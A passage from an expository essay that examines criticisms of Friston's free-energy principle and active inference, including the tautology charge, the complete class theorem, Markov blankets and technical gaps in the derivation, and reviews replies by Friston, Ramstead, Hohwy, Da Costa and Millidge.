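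Biologists have dealt with a similar charge. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a paper about a theory of language processing, recalls the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is circular. If fitness means reproductive success, the slogan means only that those who reproduce most reproduce most. The remedy was to define fitness by an organism's physical properties and its relation to its environment. A well-camouflaged moth is then fitter than a conspicuous one, even in a year when it happens to leave fewer offspring.

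Preferences could be treated the same way. Suppose an experimenter decides, before seeing any choices, that each percent of body weight a rat loses through thirst adds 1 nat to its log preference for having drunk, and that a bitter taste subtracts 2. With a precision of 1, a rat that has lost 1% should accept bitter water with probability 0.27, and one that has lost 4% with probability 0.88. If the second rat keeps refusing, the model is wrong. Under this rule, the explanation "it drank because it expected to drink" becomes a claim about dehydration and no longer depends on the word "expected".

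Some people defend the Bayesian description of behaviour with a result from statistics, the *complete class theorem*. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Under the theorem, given certain assumptions, any admissible rule is Bayes optimal for some prior, meaning it has the lowest average loss for someone who holds that prior.

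For example, someone hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains, and decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is a loss of 1, and getting wet is a loss of 4.

| Rule | Average loss if it rains | Average loss if it stays dry | Prior probability of rain that makes the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 1 | 1 | above 0.571 |
| Follow the forecast | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.077 to 0.571 |
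| Never take it | 4 | 0 | below 0.077 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 3.4 | 0.8 | none |

Each of the first three rules is best under some prior, and doing the opposite of the forecast is best under none. The theorem therefore excludes defying the forecast when the losses are fixed, but it excludes very little if the theorist may also choose the losses. For example, a person who defies the forecast might not mind rain and might use the umbrella as a parasol, so that being without it carries a loss of 4 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Defying the forecast is then the best rule for a wide range of priors. In active inference, log preferences take the place of losses, so a theorist who fits both the preferences and the beliefs has the same freedom.

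The theorem also doesn't show that anyone holds the prior it assigns to them. Someone who follows the forecast because her mother did has the same row in the table as someone who has calculated the odds.

The complete class theorem also doesn't show that behaviour minimises expected free energy, because the theorem concerns average losses and G contains entropy terms too. For example, the agent described earlier preferred a 0.8 chance of warmth to a certainty. Average loss changes linearly with the probability of warmth, so whatever losses we assign to warmth and cold, the best of the three doors is always the 0.3 door or the sure one, unless all three tie. Someone who reliably preferred the 0.8 door would therefore be hard to explain with losses for warmth and cold alone. This makes the entropy term one of the more testable parts of active inference, but the complete class theorem doesn't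 support it.

### A principle that nobody is meant to test

Andrews accepts the charge of emptiness but denies that the emptiness does any harm. Andrews distinguishes a model's *structure* from its *construal*, the interpretation that connects the structure to the world. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote a pair of equations for the concentrations of reacting chemicals. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. Somebody has to say what the symbols stand for before the equations can be true or false of the chemicals or the fish.

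On this view, the free-energy principle is a mathematical structure, and Andrews proposes calling everything built on it "FEP models". This explains how papers can use the principle to support both dualism and materialism, and both the claim that minds represent the world and the claim that they don't. The principle would contradict itself if it were a theory, but as a mathematical structure it can take any of these interpretations, just as Lotka's equations can describe fish. Asking whether the principle is true is then a category mistake, and each model has to be judged separately.

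The drawback is that a model's success doesn't support the free energy principle. Many papers present the prediction of how cultured neurons would learn as evidence for both a model of those neurons and the principle, but on Andrews's account it can support only the model.

Gershman had granted much the same point two years earlier. He writes that the free-energy principle is "unobjectionable" as a principle, meaning a set of consistent statements in a formal system, and that his questions concern the theories. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) cites Friston for the similar view that falsifiability isn't a clear goal for a mathematical construct.

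*Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) still calls minimising free energy a "physical necessity" for any system that persists as a distinguishable thing. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), an application to product design, makes the weaker claim that one can model such a system as if it minimised free energy. The stronger claim raises the question of what would happen to a system that failed to do so. Under the weaker claim, no system can fail, because an apparent failure only means that the modeller hasn't found the right description.

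The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues in a 2025 book that brains perform inference only in an idealised description of them. Friston replies in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that "as if" refers to an exact mathematical equivalence. He says inference can be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons. He compares this to the moon, which someone planning a landing needs to know has craters, but which astronomers can treat as a sphere with a position and a velocity without losing anything at their scale.

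This answers the complaint that the description is only approximate. It doesn't show that the neurons work by inference, since the equations of the Watt governor also fit a free-energy description. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also notes that surprise may equal the optimised free energy in a system that performs no Bayesian inference. Once we have assigned probabilities to a system, we can make the two equal on paper by using the exact posterior.

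Jakob Hohwy, one of the philosophers who did most to develop predictive processing, has changed his view of the free energy principle's status. In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, he called it "hostage to empirical fortune". He later argued that it is a conceptual and mathematical analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist, so the reasons for believing it are mathematical, not experimental. He says the principle is useful for regulating process theories. For example, many theories of learning assume a teacher who labels the examples, and so don't explain how a creature could tell on its own that it has made a mistake. A system that minimises free energy needs only its own sensory input and its own model, because the exact Bayesian posterior gives it a standard to fall short of, and free energy is a quantity it can compute and reduce. A process theory that conforms to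 the principle therefore doesn't need to assume a teacher.

Regulating other theories is a more interesting role for the free energy principle than being a theory nobody can test, but it requires that some theories fail to conform. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that every persisting system minimises free energy. The philosopher Daniel Williams, whom Andrews quotes, wrote in a 2020 preprint that the principle "does not advance a causal hypothesis" and gives no information about how systems produce and sustain their organisation. Suppose two neuroscientists agree that an animal persists but disagree about whether its cortex computes prediction errors. If the principle follows from persistence alone, it holds whichever of them is right.

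Hohwy could reply that the principle constrains a theory once somebody adds assumptions about the particular system. He does say that claims about brain architecture need such assumptions, but then the assumptions, rather than the principle, exclude rival mechanisms. The dispute about desires is an example. Junker and colleagues argue that the principle doesn't eliminate desires, since theorists claim to derive from it both agents with a separate array of preferences and agents without one. They think theorists have to choose between a theory with only one kind of mental state and a theory that covers all of action, and the principle can't settle that choice.

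### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

To apply the principle, one has to say where a system ends and its environment begins. Friston does this with a *Markov blanket*, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once known, make all the rest uninformative about it. Suppose a boiler heats a radiator and a sensor reads the radiator's temperature. Once the radiator's temperature is known, knowing the boiler's state doesn't help predict the reading. The radiator is therefore the sensor's Markov blanket, even though it isn't the sensor's physical boundary.

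Yet writers on the principle often treat blankets as physical boundaries, like the skin or membrane that separates an animal or a cell from the rest of the world. In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Pearl's blanket is a feature of a model that helps with calculation, while Friston's is supposed to be a feature of the world. The mathematics of Pearl's blankets doesn't establish that Friston's exist. If an engineer adds the air between radiator and sensor to the model, the sensor's blanket becomes the air, although nobody has touched the equipment.

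In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) respond to the general charge that supporters of the principle mistake properties of a model for properties of the world. They argue that the charge is itself a fallacy, and they can fairly say that the principle concerns systems that themselves carry a model of their surroundings. This defends using the word "model" for what a brain does, but it doesn't tell us which of the many blankets one could draw around a brain is the boundary of the thinker.

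A more promising reply is to define the blanket through the system's dynamics, meaning which parts directly influence which others. An experiment could then show that the engineer who leaves out the air has made a mistake. But this reply is part of an argument about the proof itself.

### Does the derivation work?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) reconstructs Friston's 2013 argument step by step. The argument begins with a system that random noise keeps disturbing and that settles into a long-run pattern, so that each state has a long-run probability. It divides the system into external, sensory, active and internal states, where the internal and external states affect each other only through the sensory and active ones. It then rewrites the movement of the internal and active states as a descent on a free energy, in which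 the internal states encode a belief about the external ones. It concludes that this belief equals the true posterior, which is why the internal states appear to infer what lies outside.

Biehl and colleagues found problems at almost every step. Papers on the principle had defined the blanket in two ways, neither of which implies the other. One definition requires that internal and external states don't directly influence each other, and the other requires that they are statistically independent once the sensory and active states are known. For example, suppose the outdoor temperature drives a sensor and the sensor drives a slow indoor gauge, with some noise everywhere. The outdoor temperature never directly influences the gauge, but the gauge still carries traces of earlier readings, which contain information about the outdoor temperature that the present reading lacks.

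They then gave a counterexample to the *free energy lemma*, the step that rewrites the movement. One can make the lemma true by defining the encoded belief as the exact posterior and letting it depend on the sensory and active states as well as the internal ones, but this assumes the inference that the lemma was supposed to prove.

Even where the lemma holds, the last step doesn't follow. The gap between belief and posterior doesn't change as the internal and active states move, but that doesn't mean the gap is zero. Suppose the encoded belief about the outdoor temperature always has the right spread but is one standard deviation too warm. The divergence from the posterior is then 0.5 nats in every state. Adding 0.5 everywhere raises the free energy without changing its slope, so the system moves exactly as it would if its belief were correct, and its movement is no evidence that it has inferred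 anything.

Some later papers avoided part of the trouble by adding a restriction on how the parts of the system drive one another. Biehl and colleagues show that this restriction, combined with the rule against direct influence, stops the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones, which makes it doubtful that they should still be called "sensory". Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the gaps can be closed.

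*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), by Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, examined simple linear systems and found the principle uninformative about many of them. One problem is an ambiguity in saying that a system's most probable state moves. Suppose a sensor reading moves towards zero at a speed equal to its size, an internal state moves towards the reading at a speed equal to the distance between them, and independent noise of equal strength disturbs each. In the long run, the internal state averages half the reading. When the reading is 1, the internal state therefore averages 0.5 and rises towards the reading at an average speed of 0.5. But the reading is falling at an average speed of 1, so the internal state's average value, which is half the reading, is falling at 0.5. The average movement of the internal state and the movement of its average value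 are thus in opposite directions. If the principle treats them as the same, it misdescribes even this two-part system.

The replies conceded a good deal. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept the ambiguity but dispute how Aguilera and colleagues treated the minima of surprise and free energy. They add that the critique helped the field understand its formalism. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the derivations largely correct and concludes that the formulation in terms of states is the wrong one for certain simple systems. He conjectures that one based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power.

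Da Costa's thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), which Friston co-supervised, carries out much of this programme. Da Costa recalls realising as a student that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. The thesis gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a thing's internal states to infer the states outside it. It also defines the blanket over paths instead of states, and assumes that sensory states directly influence internal ones but not the reverse. Under these conditions, the most likely paths of the internal and active states minimise free energy. It is still a conjecture, with partial proofs, that a blanket over paths also gives a blanket over states for large nonlinear systems in general.

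The repaired principle is narrower than the original, and better for it. It applies only to systems that meet a list of conditions, rather than to whatever persists, and whether a cell or a brain meets them has to be measured. This is hard to reconcile with the defence that nobody should expect to test the principle. Experiments can't refute the theorem itself, but they could refute the claim that it covers living things, which is what made the principle famous.

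### Credit and blame

Process theories can fail, but each combines several assumptions, so it is hard to tell which one is wrong. If a model of someone's choices does badly, the fault may lie with the idea that brains are Bayesian, the method of approximation or the details of the agent's model. Gershman therefore separates the assumptions to see which predictions follow from each.

With no restriction on the form of the agent's belief, minimising free energy is exact Bayesian inference, so no observation of a passive perceiver could favour the free-energy theory over any other exact Bayesian one. Distinctive predictions come from restricting that form, commonly by treating separate hidden causes as independent. Suppose a lamp goes out because either the bulb or the fuse has failed, each equally likely and never both. The exact posterior is 50/50. An agent that must hold independent beliefs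 about the two parts can't represent "one or the other", because any uncertainty would give some probability to both having failed or neither. Its free energy is lowest when it is certain that the bulb failed, or certain that the fuse did. Experimenters can look for this kind of overconfidence, and Gershman cites signs of such errors in human behaviour. But someone who imagined a single possible cause and acted on it would behave the same way, so the experiment would also have to rule out reasoning from small samples.

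Deriving predictive coding requires even more assumptions, namely a hierarchical model, independent Gaussian beliefs, a quadratic approximation to free energy and a step-by-step method of descending it. Gershman thinks there is ample evidence for predictive coding, but that it supports all these assumptions together and so only partly supports the free-energy component. He also does not consider the value of information distinctive to the framework, since ordinary Bayesian planners seek information too.

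He also questions the link between probability and preference. Someone born into poverty may find a lack of basic goods highly probable without liking it. The usual answer is that evolution equipped us to treat bad states as improbable, since ancestors who spent much time in them left fewer descendants. Because this is a claim about people's expectations, one could test it by separately measuring what they expect and what they want.

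In 2017, Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright challenged the ambition to unify by comparing the leading hypotheses about what dopamine neurons do: that they produce the pleasure of rewards, that they make rewards attractive, and that they signal reward prediction errors. They concluded that the evidence favours *explanatory pluralism*, the view that several partial explanations will coexist, over a single theory of the brain. On this view, Friston's proposal that dopamine signals precision is one more hypothesis alongside the others.

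A defender could say that having several mechanisms is no threat to the framework, because one formalism may cover them all. Andrews's position allows this, and Andrews criticises a later paper by Colombo and Wright for assuming without argument that the probabilities in the principle are objective features of organisms. But this defence gives up the claim that made the unification attractive. A notation that can express every hypothesis about dopamine doesn't help us find out which one is right.

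Beren Millidge, a former contributor who co-wrote several of the papers on expected free energy and on control as inference, reassesses the theory in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024). In his doctoral work, he had hoped to improve on reinforcement learning by scaling up active inference with deep neural networks. This worked about as well as deep reinforcement learning, and he concluded that the flexible model of the world is what scales, whichever theory it is used with. He now regards the two theories as essentially equivalent, with "relatively little special sauce" in active inference, and finds the evidence from neuroscience "quite weak". He would rather work out the brain's algorithms from the data and then look for their Bayesian interpretation.

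Millidge says he knows the literature best up to 2020 and 2021, so his judgement of the neuroscience may underweight newer work such as the predictions for cultured neurons. He still values the theory as a language for modelling agents in small discrete worlds, and he credits it with drawing attention to Bayesian methods that may one day scale. That fairly describes a useful tool, but one far more limited than a theory of everything that persists.

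### Planning without the principle

Most of these objections don't apply to planning as inference, because it isn't a theory of cells, brains or what it takes to exist. It needs no Markov blanket, since the designer specifies what the agent can observe and do, and Levine's derivation holds whether or not the agent could survive. It also doesn't depend on rewards really being predictions, because the optimality variable is openly an invention. It can be tested like any other planning method, by checking whether the mathematics is sound and how well the method does on problems with known answers. Some versions have already failed such tests. In the gamble with known odds, plain conditioning on success gave bad plans, and researchers replaced it.

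Active inference can be protected in the same way. Biehl and colleagues point out that their objections don't apply to models that simply assume an agent minimises expected free energy. The planners that visited cues and checked rocks are models of this kind, and they would work just as well if the free-energy principle were false. But these models give no reason why agents *must* plan this way, so the information term needs a separate justification, such as good results in tasks where it helps to gather information before acting.

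Planning as inference has the same problem as fitted preferences. Rewards inferred from someone's choices explain those choices no better than fitted preferences did in the two-bottle example. Anyone who claims that the rat at the fork actually passes messages backward from the cheese is proposing a process theory, which needs the same kind of evidence from behaviour and neurons as Friston's does.
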